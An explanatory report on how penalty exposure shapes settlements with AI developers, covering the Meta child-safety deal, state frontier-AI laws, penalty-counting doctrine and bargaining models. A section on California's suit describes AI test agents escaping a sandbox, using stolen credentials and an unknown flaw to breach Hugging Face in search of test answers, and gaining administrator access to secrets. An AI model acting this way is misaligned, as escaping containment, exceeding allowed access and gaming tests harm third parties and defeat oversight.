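# How theoretical penalty exposure shapes negotiated outcomes with AI developers

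## Penalties, settlements and the laws that reach AI developers

Nominal exposure, or theoretical penalty exposure, is the most a company could owe if a government proved every violation it alleges and a court fined each one at the maximum rate. Few cases get that far. Most government suits against large companies end in a settlement in which the company pays much less and usually promises to change something about how it operates. Regulators can now bring such cases against AI developers, so it matters whether a very large theoretical penalty wins real safety commitments or only sets the starting point for negotiating a smaller payment.

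A case against Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, shows how far a settlement can fall below the theoretical maximum penalty. California, Colorado, Kentucky and New Jersey went to trial in August 2026 on claims that Meta had designed its apps to hook children and had hidden the risks. OPB's *'Profits won.' The child safety trial against Meta kicks off* (2026) reports that the states had submitted a calculation, which Meta disputed, putting the maximum penalty at about $1.4 trillion. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, said the states sought no specific amount. Pressed for a number, he pointed to Meta's revenue of about $200 billion the year before and said, "Maybe more. Maybe less." Eight days after the trial opened, Meta settled with 47 states, the District of Columbia and three territories for at most $17.1 billion, a total that the Georgia Attorney General's Office's *Carr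 Announces Largest Big Tech Settlement in History* (2026) confirms.

That is about 1.2% of the trillion-dollar figure and under 9% of Bonta's. The settlement discount, the share of a benchmark that a settlement does not collect, was therefore nearly 99% against nominal exposure. The comparison is rough because the settlement also closed the claims of many states whose consumer-law cases were not before the court in August, and the $1.4 trillion figure does not include those claims.

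### How an enforcement case runs

An enforcement case starts with an investigation, usually private, in which an agency or a group of state attorneys general demands documents and testimony. *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial* (Ortutay, 2026) traces the Meta case to an inquiry that eight attorneys general led after newspaper reports, the first of them in The Wall Street Journal in 2021. In many cases, the two sides settle while the investigation is still open, and the government files its complaint and the settlement together.

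If talks fail, the government files a complaint, which sets out the laws it believes the company broke and asks a court for money, an order changing the company's conduct, or both. Twenty-nine states did this in the Meta case in 2023. Once the complaint is filed, the nominal exposure has a formula, though often no public total. The states told the court that they were multiplying the fines in state law by the number of violations, which they based on an estimate of how many teenagers and young users Meta had affected, according to Insurance Journal's *Meta Says States Seek $1.4 Trillion in Penalties* (2026). The violation count is the number of separate violations that a court recognises.

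In June 2026, before trial, Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers refused to dismiss the states' claims against Meta. She also held that Meta had not met the parental-notice and consent rules of the federal children's privacy law, if that law applied to it, according to JURIST's *Meta agrees to court-enforced limits on teen social media use* (2026). Such a ruling does not change nominal exposure, but it raises the expected judgment, which is the chance of losing multiplied by the likely award.

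How lenient a settlement looks depends on whether it is compared with the theoretical exposure or the expected judgment. Suppose a company faces a theoretical exposure of $1 trillion, but its lawyers estimate a one-half chance of losing and a likely award of $10 billion if it does. The expected judgment is $5 billion. If the company settles for $4 billion, the discount is 99.6% against the theoretical exposure and 20% against the expected judgment. Both figures are correct, but a headline that gives only the 99.6% makes a defensible settlement look far too lenient.

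Outsiders rarely know the expected judgment, but the Meta case offered hints. Judge Gonzalez Rogers called the states' proposed penalties extreme and Meta's counterproposal of $4 million underwhelming for a business of its size, according to KQED's *Meta Faces Up to $1.4 Trillion Reckoning as Youth-Addiction Trial Opens* (2026). Her view carried unusual weight because the jury was only advisory and she had the final decision on liability and remedies, as Fortune's *Meta faces $1.4 trillion threat* (2026) explains.

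Settlement talks can succeed at any stage, including the middle of a trial. A judge has to approve a settlement that takes the form of a court order, but the review can be quick. The Daily Journal reported that Judge Gonzalez Rogers said she received the Meta document at 6 a.m., raised concerns about ways around the parental controls, said she would not prolong the litigation "for a tweak", and entered the judgment later that day.

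### What a settlement contains

Apart from the payment, a settlement consists mainly of conduct terms, which require or forbid actions. Meta accepted an order against further misleading statements about its safety features, which mostly repeats what the law already demanded. It also accepted a change to its product, a default limit of two hours a day for users under 18 that only a parent can lift, according to the California Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026). For an AI developer, the equivalent of that product change is a safety commitment, a conduct term that changes how the developer builds, tests, releases or monitors a system.

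Conduct terms in a settlement can also go further than a court could order. In *Are the Meta Settlement Terms a Win for Kids*, Jackson (2026) describes critics' objection that the states won concessions that would not have survived constitutional review if a statute or a court had imposed them. If the critics are right, losing at trial might have cost Meta more money but changed its apps less. Comparing a settlement with a verdict therefore requires looking at the conduct terms as well as the money.

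The consequences of breaking a settlement depend on its legal form. A consent decree, also called a consent judgment, is a settlement that a court enters as its own order. If a company disobeys it, the court can hold the company in contempt and impose fines or other sanctions. The Meta deal takes this form. Only the participating governments and the courts can enforce it, as JURIST notes, so a parent who believes Meta has broken the agreement cannot sue to enforce it.

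A consent order is a settlement that an agency issues as its own order. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer-protection agency, often settles this way. An agency cannot hold a company in contempt and has to ask a court for penalties. The FTC generally cannot fine a firm for a first deceptive act, but it can seek fines if the firm breaches an order.

Contempt proceedings are slow, and nobody knows the sanction in advance. A stipulated penalty addresses both problems by fixing in the settlement a sum due for each day or instance of breach, such as $25,000 for every day that a required safety test is late. Somebody also has to notice the breach, so many settlements make the company pay an independent assessor, an outside person or firm that checks compliance and reports to the regulator. Meta's assessor is an auditor who must report regularly and may take concerns to the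 attorneys general.

Companies also tend to insist on settling without admitting wrongdoing, as Meta did. Meta's settlement left individuals, schools and school districts free to pursue their own claims, and an admission would have given them evidence.

### The penalty rules that reach an AI developer

Three states have passed laws aimed at developers of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI systems. New York's definition covers models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. The main penalties in all three laws apply to "large frontier developers", those with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

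California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, came first. Its penalty section, reproduced in Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15*, covers four violations: not publishing or sending a required document, making a prohibited false or misleading statement, not reporting a safety incident, and not following the developer's own published safety framework. The law took effect on January 1, 2026, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025).

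The amended text of New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, in the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), covers the same four failures. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the amendment on March 27, 2026, and the law takes effect at the start of 2027, according to the law-firm alert *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The Illinois General Assembly's *SB0315* adds a fifth failure, which is not having an outside party audit the developer's compliance. The audit duty begins in 2028, a year after the rest of the Illinois law, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026).

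The older laws in the table can apply to AI developers even though they were not written for AI. California's False Advertising Law (Public.Law, *Business and Professions Code section 17536*) and Florida's Deceptive and Unfair Trade Practices Act apply to any business that misleads consumers. The federal Children's Online Privacy Protection Act (COPPA) applies to online services, including chatbots, that collect data from children under 13 without their parents' consent.

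| Rule | Maximum penalty | Charged on | Who enforces | In force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | $1 million | Each violation | Attorney General only | Since January 1, 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act, as amended | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for each later one | Each violation | Attorney General | From January 1, 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for each later one | Each violation | Attorney General only | From January 1, 2027; audits from January 1, 2028 |
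| California False Advertising Law | $2,500 | Each violation | Attorney General, district attorneys, county counsel, city attorneys | Yes |
| Florida Deceptive and Unfair Trade Practices Act | $10,000 | Each wilful violation | Attorney General and state attorneys | Yes |
| COPPA (federal) | $53,088, at the rate the FTC set in January 2025 | Each violation | FTC; state attorneys general may also sue | Yes |
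| EU AI Act, Article 101 (general-purpose models) | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | The developer's turnover | European Commission | Fines since August 2, 2026 |

New York and Illinois add a charge of $1,000 a day for a large developer that fails to file a required disclosure statement.

A penalty of $2,500 per violation for misleading the public can add up to more than a safety statute's cap of $1 million per violation, because it can apply to many more violations. Neither kind of law has an overall ceiling, since the safety statutes' caps also apply per violation. But a missing safety framework or an unreported incident is one event inside one company, whereas a government can argue that a misleading public statement is a separate violation for each user who relied on it. At $2,500 each, 400 violations total $1 million, and a consumer chatbot can reach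 400 people in minutes.

The safety statutes are also vague about how to count violations. SB 53's penalty section has no rule for a failure that lasts for months or affects several models. Another California statute, the AI Transparency Act, sets a penalty of $5,000 per violation and counts each day as a separate violation (Public.Law, *Business and Professions Code section 22757.4*). A year-long breach would carry a penalty of $1.825 million, more than SB 53's maximum for one violation. A developer facing an SB 53 claim could argue that the legislature would have specified daily counting if it had intended it, as it did in the AI Transparency Act.

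Legislators chose the low caps over higher ones. SB 1047, the stricter California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, would have set fines of up to 10% of the cost of computing power for a first violation and 30% for later ones, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. A first fine for a model that cost $1 billion in compute could have reached $100 million. Amendments to SB 53 cut its maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million, according to a California Legislature analysis of the bill. New York's legislators cut their maximums from $10 million and $30 million to $1 million and $3 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. At the signing of the Illinois law, the state's attorney general, Kwame Raoul, said "one could argue that $3 million is not enough", as quoted in Fisher Phillips' *Strict AI Safety Rules Coming to Illinois*.

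*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes SB 53 as a way to generate evidence about AI risks for later policy, with companies designing their own safety practices and governments checking the claims. A law with that purpose may not need a ruinous penalty, but a small one gives an attorney general little to bargain with. Since the law applies only to firms with revenue above $500 million, a $1 million fine is always less than 0.2% of a year's revenue. The European ceiling rises with revenue. At 3%, it would be about $6 billion for a firm with Meta's 2025 revenue of $201 billion. The Commission can also accept commitments from a developer and make them binding.

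Private plaintiffs do not add to the pressure under the frontier laws either. New York and Illinois expressly bar private suits, and California lets only its attorney general seek the penalties, though employees who report dangers can sue over retaliation, as Wilson Sonsini notes. A separate California law does allow private suits over companion chatbots, which users treat as friends or partners. SB 1119, enacted in September 2026, requires independent child-safety audits and lets a child who suffers actual harm, or the child's parent, sue, according to WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026).

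For now, an American regulator who wants to threaten an AI developer with a billion-dollar penalty has to use consumer or privacy law. That may affect what the regulator can get in a settlement, because a claim that a company deceived its users leads more naturally to a promise to stop deceiving them than to a promise about how it tests its next model.

### Two possible answers and the evidence for each

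Large penalty exposure may work as leverage, because a company that fears a catastrophic judgment, even an unlikely one, accepts safety commitments it would otherwise refuse. Alternatively, exposure may have little effect on settlements, because both sides know that no court will award the maximum and so settle for a customary amount on customary terms.

Opinion on the Meta deal split along these lines within days. Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, whose state stayed out, called it a "weak payoff attempt" (Eastman, 2026, *Meta Agrees to $17.1 Billion Multistate Settlement Over Alleged Harm*). Holly Grosshans of Common Sense Media, a children's advocacy group, told Jackson that it was imperfect but contained many of the protections her group had fought for. Both judged the deal against what they wanted, so neither remark helps much in determining what Meta would have agreed to if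 the theoretical penalty had been a hundred times smaller.

The idea that penalty exposure works as leverage would gain support if higher exposure went with stricter conduct terms in otherwise similar cases. Those terms would have to go beyond what the law already required and what the company already did, and the company would have to keep to them. Further support would come from a company conceding more after a ruling that raised its expected judgment. If settlements are instead just discounted payments, we would expect payments to follow past settlements or the company's ability to pay, conduct terms to be much the same whether the exposure is $10 million or $10 billion, and companies to settle, pay and offend again.

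A correlation between exposure and strict terms does not show that exposure influences the bargain, because serious misconduct produces both. Better evidence comes from changes in the maximum fine that are unrelated to the defendant's behaviour, such as those made by a new statute, and from experiments in which researchers set the stakes. Researchers also need to measure money and conduct terms separately, because a company may pay more in exchange for weaker conduct terms.

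## How a large penalty claim is calculated and what courts award

Nominal exposure is the product of three numbers:

nominal exposure = maximum penalty per violation × violation count × number of defendants

The legislature sets the penalty per violation, and the government decides how many defendants to sue. Consumer-protection statutes usually leave it to the judge to count the violations, and the total can range from thousands of dollars to billions depending on that count.

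### California's suit over the Hugging Face intrusion

On November 16, 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, over a break-in by its AI agents, programs that use a model and software tools to carry out tasks with little human direction. In July, OpenAI was testing the hacking abilities of experimental models running as agents when they escaped their sealed test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, reports that the agents used stolen credentials and a previously unknown software flaw.

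California alleges that about 700 of OpenAI's agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face over two and a half days (Xinhua, *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures*, 2026). Hugging Face concluded that the agents were looking for the answers to the cybersecurity test, and found that they had reached five customer datasets. *California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that OpenAI learned of the attack only days later, when Hugging Face told it.

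Bonta argues that this was one incident among many. He alleges that OpenAI told his investigators about more than 80 times it lost control of agents during testing, and that it had made only 27 of them public. In one, agents gained administrator access to the system that stores OpenAI's own passwords and keys. OpenAI spokesman Drew Pusateri said the suit appeared to single out one company for a problem that every major AI lab has identified. He said OpenAI had published technical and independent reports on the intrusion and strengthened its safeguards.

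California's suit relies on its Unfair Competition Law, which forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and on the law of public nuisance. Under the Unfair Competition Law, the state seeks $2,500 per violation from each of two defendants: the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that governs the group, and OpenAI Group PBC, its for-profit company. Reports of the suit give no total. The violation counts in this table are illustrations, and the state has not adopted them.

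| What counts as one violation | Violation count | Maximum for two defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Each incident that OpenAI had not made public | 53 | $265,000 |
| Each loss-of-control incident | 80 | $400,000 |
| Each agent in the Hugging Face attack | 700 | $3.5 million |
| Each Californian whom OpenAI misled | 1,000,000 | $5 billion |

California precedent favours the last row for a claim of deception. In *People v. Superior Court (Jayhill)*, a 1973 case about door-to-door encyclopedia sellers, the state's Supreme Court counted one violation for each person who heard the false statements, however many each person heard. But the state then has to prove who the audience was. When California sued Johnson & Johnson over its marketing of pelvic mesh implants, the trial judge counted about 275,000 violations, mostly from brochures, websites and sales contacts, and charged $1,250 for each, a total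 of $344 million. In 2022 an appeal court cut this to about $302 million because the state had not shown what sales representatives said in conversations with doctors.

OpenAI could make a similar argument. Millions of Californians use ChatGPT, but far fewer have read what the company published about containing its test models.

Violations in the claim about the testing itself can't be counted by audience size, so a judge would more naturally count incidents. The resulting maximum would be far smaller, and only the deception claim could reach billions of dollars. California also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged violations, and that sum does not depend on the violation count.

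### Why California used general law

SB 53 was already in force when the agents escaped. It requires developers to report critical safety incidents, but loss of control over a model counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. Another part of the definition covers harm from a catastrophic risk, which the statute defines as a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The Hugging Face intrusion exposed data and injured nobody. According to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026), state officials said the intrusion fell below the reporting threshold.

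That gap is a likely reason for Bonta's choice of law, though reports of the suit do not attribute that reason to him. He might also have sued under SB 53's provisions on false statements and safety frameworks. Five violations at the $1 million maximum would have totaled $5 million, more than any of the first three rows of the table and far less than the last.

Unlike SB 53 or a deception claim, public nuisance law lets a court order a defendant to end an unreasonable interference with rights that a community shares. Such an order could govern how OpenAI isolates and monitors models during tests, which would come close to a court-imposed safety commitment.

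The closest California precedent is a lead paint case. Ten cities and counties sued paint makers, and in 2014 a trial judge ordered three companies to pay $1.15 billion into a fund for removing lead from homes. An appeals court limited the order to houses built before 1951, which cut the amount to about $409 million, and the companies settled for $305 million in 2019. The courts based the amount they ordered on the cost of the clean-up, not on a count of violations.

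Courts elsewhere have been less receptive to nuisance claims. In 2021, Oklahoma's Supreme Court threw out a $465 million nuisance judgment against Johnson & Johnson over opioids, holding that nuisance law does not cover the marketing of a lawful product. OpenAI will probably argue that software testing is even further from the doctrine's purpose.

### The other state suits against OpenAI

Florida sued first, on June 1, 2026, naming five OpenAI entities and the chief executive, Sam Altman, personally. The *Complaint* (Florida Attorney General's Office, 2026) accuses them of marketing ChatGPT as safe and reliable while it aided violent attackers, encouraged vulnerable people toward suicide and collected data from children under 13 without their parents' consent. Florida wants up to $10,000 for each wilful violation, damages, including punitive damages, and an injunction requiring verifiable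 parental consent. Florida law treats a violation as wilful if the company should have known that its conduct was unfair or deceptive, so the state does not need to prove intent.

The only total in Florida's demand is "greater than" $50,000, a formality that establishes the court's jurisdiction. The possible penalty again depends on how many violations the court counts. Florida alleges that tens of thousands of its ChatGPT users are under 13. If a judge counted one violation for each of 20,000 such children, the maximum would be $200 million per defendant and $1.2 billion for all six. OpenAI replied that it had already introduced safeguards for young users, according to Entrepreneur's *Florida Is Suing Sam Altman and OpenAI Over Public Safety Risks*.

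Within two weeks, a coalition of state attorneys general was also investigating OpenAI, which said it was cooperating (Bloomberg Law, *OpenAI Probed by Coalition of State Attorneys General*, 2026). In mid-October, at least eight states sued separately: Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. Arizona alleges that ChatGPT encourages teenagers to share personal information and sometimes discourages them from telling parents or the authorities (Levy, *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*, 2026). The eight states want financial penalties and court-ordered safeguards (Scripps News, *OpenAI faces lawsuits from 8 states over ChatGPT's impact on children*, 2026). Pusateri said OpenAI wanted policies that cover the whole industry, "not just one company".

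Oregon followed on November 17 with the one suit that has a stated total, at least $2.035 billion. The state accuses OpenAI of misrepresenting ChatGPT as safe for children and of selling a teenage version whose safeguards are easy to bypass. Its evidence includes a test by the children's advocacy group Common Sense Media, in which ChatGPT offered no crisis or medical resource for about a quarter of 201 prompts that called for a crisis response. OpenAI pointed to its parental controls, break reminders and protections that vary with a user's age.

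Oregon is claiming $2.035 billion in damages and wants civil penalties on top of that, according to Megaw's *Oregon Says ChatGPT's Teen Safety Tools Don't Work* (2026). The penalty formula therefore does not produce the $2.035 billion figure. Neither Megaw's article nor OPB's *Oregon AG sues OpenAI, claims company knowingly endangers teens* (2026) gives the calculation behind it. ChatGPT has hundreds of thousands of users in Oregon, so the claim works out to between about $2,000 and $10,000 per user.

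To win damages, a state has to prove a loss, while a penalty requires only a violation. Having to prove a loss may be awkward for Oregon, since its attorney general, Dan Rayfield, told OPB that incidents across the country, rather than any specific one in the state, had prompted the suit. Oregon's share of the Meta settlement in August was a little over $125 million, according to the Oregon Department of Justice's *AG Rayfield Announces Landmark Settlement with Meta to Protect Kids* (2026), or about 6% of what the state now seeks from OpenAI.

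As of early December 2026, the California and Oregon suits are less than three weeks old, and no court has set a penalty in any of these cases.

### How judges choose the amount

When a state proves its case, the judge sets a penalty up to the maximum. California's Unfair Competition Law tells the judge to consider how serious the misconduct was, how long it lasted, whether it was wilful and the defendant's net worth, among other things. New Jersey judges use a similar list of factors, and a recent case there shows how much discretion it gives them.

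The defendant was a car dealer, BM Motor Cars. According to the law firm Troutman Pepper Locke's blog, Regulatory Oversight, the dealer had signed a consent order in 2018 over its sales practices. The order warned that any later violation would count as a repeat offence, which doubles New Jersey's maximum penalty per violation from $10,000 to $20,000. The state sued again in 2023. In October 2025 the court found 511 violations, including 14 violations of the consent order, and imposed the maximum for each, a total of $10.19 million.

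The dealer objected that it had never had a chance to respond to the state's request for the maximum penalty. The court reconsidered and cut the penalty to $793,500 in January 2026. It still found bad faith and called the breach of the earlier order a significant aggravating factor, but it wanted a sum "not so astronomical as to be entirely unjust". The dealer then argued that it could not pay, and in April the court reduced the penalty to $155,800, about $305 per violation and 1.5% of the first award.

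The court changed its view of a reasonable total between October and April, although the violations were the same, and then worked back to a rate per violation that would produce that total. The dealer told the court that it had expected to owe less than $20,000, because earlier New Jersey courts had not gone above $75,000 even for hundreds of violations. This is a litigant's argument made after the fact, so it deserves some suspicion. If it is true, the dealer paid attention to past awards and ignored a statutory maximum of $10 million, even with a consent order already against it.

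The court cut the dealer's penalty in April so that the dealer could pay and stay in business. OpenAI, valued at $852 billion, could hardly ask for a reduction for that reason. It could still cite the lack of proven consumer harm and the size of past awards, as the dealer did. The first argument may not help much, since the New Jersey court had found in January that the violations harmed the public even without evidence of consumer complaints.

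### Constitutional limits

Two clauses of the US Constitution also limit what a court can award. The Eighth Amendment forbids excessive fines. In *United States v. Bajakajian* (1998), the Supreme Court held that a payment breaks this rule if it is "grossly disproportional" to the gravity of the offence. The government had tried to keep all of the $357,144 a traveller had failed to declare when leaving the country. In *Timbs v. Indiana* (2019), the court confirmed that the rule also binds the states.

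California's Supreme Court applied the rule in a 2005 case about a $14.8 million penalty on R.J. Reynolds for giving away cigarettes. It named four considerations: the defendant's culpability, the relation between the harm and the penalty, the penalties in similar statutes, and the defendant's ability to pay. On the third, OpenAI's lawyers could point to SB 53 and argue that the legislature thought $1 million enough for a frontier developer's safety violation, so a penalty in the billions for related conduct must be excessive. California could reply that it is punishing deception of the public, for which the legislature set no overall cap.

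In suits between private parties, the limit comes from the Due Process Clause. The Supreme Court held in 1919 that damages fixed by statute are unconstitutional if they are "wholly disproportioned to the offense". In *Wakefield v. ViSalus*, a jury found that a marketing company had made about 1.85 million illegal robocalls, which came to $925 million at the statutory minimum of $500 per call. In 2022 a federal appeals court accepted that $500 for one call was lawful, but told the trial judge to consider whether the total was so large that it violated due process.

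Neither clause sets a number, so neither a defendant nor a government can know in advance what the limit will be in a given case. A government can plead a trillion dollars, but it has to expect that a judge will reduce any amount that looks out of proportion to the harm.

### What large claims have produced

The best-known large claim to collapse was a private class action under Illinois's biometric privacy law, which allows $1,000 for each negligent violation and $5,000 for each reckless or intentional one. The hamburger chain White Castle made its staff scan their fingerprints to open pay stubs and use computers. A manager, Latrina Cothron, sued because the company had not obtained the consent the law requires. In 2023 the Illinois Supreme Court ruled four to three that each scan, not each worker, counted as a separate violation. White Castle estimated its exposure at more than $17 billion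 for as many as 9,500 workers.

The majority acknowledged the size of that figure but said that trial judges could award less, and it suggested that the legislature revisit the law. In 2024 White Castle settled for about $9.4 million, and Illinois amended the statute so that each person can recover only once. The settlement was close to the $9.5 million that White Castle would have owed if it had won the argument about counting, at $1,000 for each of 9,500 workers.

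The railroad BNSF took a case under the same law to a jury. The jurors found 45,600 reckless or intentional violations, one for each driver whose fingerprints the railroad's system had scanned, and the judge entered a judgment of $228 million, or $5,000 per violation. After the White Castle ruling, the judge decided that damages were discretionary and ordered a new trial on the amount. BNSF then settled for $75 million.

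Juries have also reached large verdicts against technology firms. In September 2025, a federal jury in San Francisco ordered Google to pay $425.7 million for collecting data from people who had switched off a tracking setting. The plaintiffs' lawyers had asked for about $31 billion. In March 2026, a New Mexico jury ordered Meta to pay $375 million for misleading the public about child safety on its apps. The state had sought roughly $2 billion. The award equals 75,000 violations at the state's maximum penalty of $5,000 each.

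| Case | Maximum or sum claimed | Outcome | Outcome as share of claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| California v. Johnson & Johnson | $688 million | $302 million after appeal | 44% |
| BNSF fingerprint scans | $228 million | $75 million settlement after verdict | 33% |
| New Mexico v. Meta | About $2 billion | $375 million verdict | Under 20% |
| New Jersey v. BM Motor Cars | $10.19 million | $155,800 after two reconsiderations | 1.5% |
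| Google tracking | About $31 billion | $425.7 million verdict | 1.4% |
| White Castle fingerprint scans | More than $17 billion | $9.4 million settlement before trial | Under 0.1% |

In the four cases where a large company faced a verdict or a judgment, the first award fell between $228 million and $426 million, while the claims ranged from $228 million to $31 billion. The largest claim was more than a hundred times the smallest, but the award was less than twice as large. This is weak evidence, because these are prominent cases rather than a random sample and the conduct differed in each. But it fits the approach of the New Jersey court, which openly started from a total that seemed fair.

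Tried cases are a poor guide to the rest because they tend to be the ones where the two sides disagreed most about what a court would do. A company that knows it will lose badly usually pays before trial, and a state with a weak case usually settles for little or drops it. The average award at trial can therefore be higher or lower than what courts would have awarded in the cases that settled.

Verdicts also provide almost no information about safety commitments, because a jury's penalty is only a sum of money. Any order about conduct comes separately from the judge, often much later or after the parties have negotiated it. Past awards do affect cases that never reach trial, because lawyers on both sides use them to estimate the expected judgment, which sets their bargaining range.

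## What bargaining models and experiments predict

Economists have modelled settlement since the early 1970s. The standard model uses only what each side expects a court to award and what a trial would cost that side. These determine the range of payments that both sides would prefer to a trial. The maximum penalty is not an input, so raising it changes the bargain only if it changes what a court would probably award or what the company fears a court might award.

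### The settlement range

A regulator that goes to trial collects the expected judgment, on average, and pays for its own lawyers, experts and staff. It therefore does better by accepting any offer above the expected judgment minus those costs. The company loses the expected judgment at trial, on average, and pays its own costs, so it does better by settling for anything less than the sum of the two.

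regulator's minimum = expected judgment − regulator's costs

company's maximum = expected judgment + company's costs

Suppose a regulator sues an AI developer over misleading safety claims. The maximum penalty is $2 billion, but both sides think the regulator has a 50% chance of proving liability, and that a judge who found liability would award 5% of the maximum, or $100 million. A trial would cost the regulator $20 million and the company $40 million. The expected judgment is $50 million, so the regulator accepts anything above $30 million and the company pays anything up to $90 million. If they settle at the midpoint, the company pays $60 million.

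A $30 million settlement is a 98.5% discount from nominal exposure, and a $90 million settlement is a 95.5% discount. A discount anywhere in that range can occur without any weakness on the regulator's part. At $90 million, the regulator has obtained the most the company would pay to avoid a trial, which is 80% more than the expected judgment. A weak settlement of $20 million would be a 99% discount, almost the same as the 98.5% discount the regulator could defend.

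Doubling the maximum penalty raises nominal exposure to $4 billion. If the judge still awards 5% of it, the expected judgment is $100 million and the range runs from $80 million to $140 million. If the judge still awards $100 million because that total seems fair, the range does not change. The awards against large companies in the previous section look more like the second case, since they varied far less than the claims did.

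The two sides may also disagree about how a trial would turn out. Landeo's (2014) survey *Law and Economics and Tort Litigation Institutions* describes a 1982 model by the economist Steven Shavell, in which a case goes to trial when the plaintiff's estimate of the award exceeds the defendant's by more than their combined costs. Those costs are $60 million in the example. If the regulator expects $105 million from a trial and the company expects to lose $30 million, the regulator will take no less than $85 million and the company will pay no more than $70 million, so they cannot settle.

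### A small chance of a ruinous award

So far the judge in the example awards either $100 million or nothing. Suppose instead there is a 49% chance of $100 million and a 1% chance of the full $2 billion. The expected judgment rises from $50 million to $69 million, and the range becomes $49 million to $109 million. Nominal exposure now affects the bargain, but only weighted by its 1% probability.

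The company may also fear consequences beyond the penalty. A $2 billion judgment could put it in breach of its loan terms, scare off customers or stop a planned share sale. If the company treats that outcome as a loss of $5 billion, the most it would pay to settle rises to $139 million, while the least the regulator would accept stays at $49 million. Rhee, a law professor, similarly argues that the standard model understates the cost of a dispute because it counts legal fees but ignores how widely the possible outcomes vary. A company that dislikes risk is more likely to settle, and for a larger sum.

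This is the best theoretical argument that nominal exposure works as leverage, but it depends on the company's size and on whether the company believes the 1% figure. A $2 billion award would hurt a startup far more than it would hurt Meta. A judge would probably find a claim large enough to ruin Meta excessive, and an appeals court would probably reduce it. As a claim grows, the potential loss gets larger but less likely, so nobody can say in general whether a $1.4 trillion claim frightens a company more than a $50 billion one.

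### When the company knows more than the regulator

Bebchuk (1984), in *Litigation and Settlement under Imperfect Information*, modelled a dispute in which the defendant knows how likely it is to lose at trial and the plaintiff does not. The plaintiff makes a single demand, and the defendant either accepts it or goes to trial. An AI developer often has a similar information advantage over a regulator, because it has read its own test logs and internal messages and the regulator has seen only some of them.

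In a version of the earlier example, half of the developers that the regulator might sue have damaging records and an 80% chance of losing, and the other half have clean records and a 20% chance. The likely award is still $100 million, and the costs are unchanged. A developer with a damaging record would pay up to $120 million to settle (an expected award of $80 million plus $40 million in costs), and one with a clean record would pay up to $60 million. The regulator cannot tell them apart, so it has two sensible demands. If it asks for $60 million, everyone accepts. If it asks for $120 million, the developers with damaging records accept and the others go to trial, where the regulator's expected gain after costs is zero. Either way, it collects $60 million per developer on average.

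If the likely award rises to $200 million, the cautious demand brings in $80 million and the tough demand brings in $110 million on average. The regulator now makes the tough demand, and half the cases go to trial. This agrees with Bebchuk's general result, as Landeo summarises it, that trials become more likely when the potential award is larger, legal costs are lower or there is more uncertainty about the defendant.

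Higher stakes therefore bring in more money but fewer settlements, and a regulator that wants safety commitments from every developer loses the chance to negotiate them with the half that refuses. The regulator can avoid this trade-off by learning more before it makes a demand, as California's investigators did when they found out about incidents that OpenAI had not made public before suing the company. Such an investigation can strengthen the regulator's bargaining position more than a larger maximum penalty, because the regulator learns which demand the company will accept.

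### Threats that the regulator might not carry out

The model assumes that the regulator would go to trial. Under California's SB 53, one violation carries a penalty of at most $1 million. If the regulator had a 50% chance of winning the maximum and a trial cost it $5 million, it would lose $4.5 million on average by going to trial. A regulator that cared only about money would drop the case, so a company that knew this could refuse to pay anything.

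A company that expects the regulator to sue might still pay a few million dollars to avoid its own legal bills. How much it will pay depends largely on what it believes about the regulator, and a public official has reasons to sue that a private plaintiff lacks. The first judgment under a new statute makes later cases easier to win, and an attorney general who threatens to sue and then drops the case will have less success with the next threat. These motives raise the payment above what the company would offer if only a single case were at stake.

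A threat can also be too large to carry out. Collecting $1.4 trillion from Meta would bankrupt the company and might shut down services that millions of the state's residents use. Few elected officials would want to do that, and the company's lawyers know it. Once the nominal exposure exceeds what officials would want to collect, increasing it adds nothing to the threat.

### Companies that cannot pay

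*The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) analyzes what happens when a party's possible liability exceeds its assets. Someone with $30,000 who causes $100,000 of harm faces a penalty of only $30,000 in practice, and will behave accordingly. Shavell also describes an electricity company with $100 million in assets that builds a nuclear plant capable of causing billions of dollars in losses, because it can lose no more than $100 million.

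In the model, a party chooses how much to spend on care, x. More care lowers the probability of an accident, p(x), which would cause losses of L. Society does best when the party minimises the cost of care plus expected losses:

x + p(x) × L

A party that is not averse to risk and whose assets, A, are smaller than L minimises something else when it has to pay for any accident it causes:

x + p(x) × A

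Suppose an AI developer has $100 million in assets, and a $1 million testing programme would cut the chance of a $1 billion accident from 1.5% to 1%. The programme would save society $5 million on average but save the developer only $500,000, half of one percent of its assets, so the developer does not test. Raising the maximum liability from $1 billion to $100 billion would not change this decision, because the developer still could not lose more than its $100 million.

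The developer does test if it is liable only for failing to take proper care and testing counts as proper care. Spending $1 million on the testing programme is then worth it, because it removes an expected loss of $1.5 million. Shavell found that this kind of rule gives a stronger incentive, though it still fails when assets are low enough. In this example, a developer with $50 million would still skip the test.

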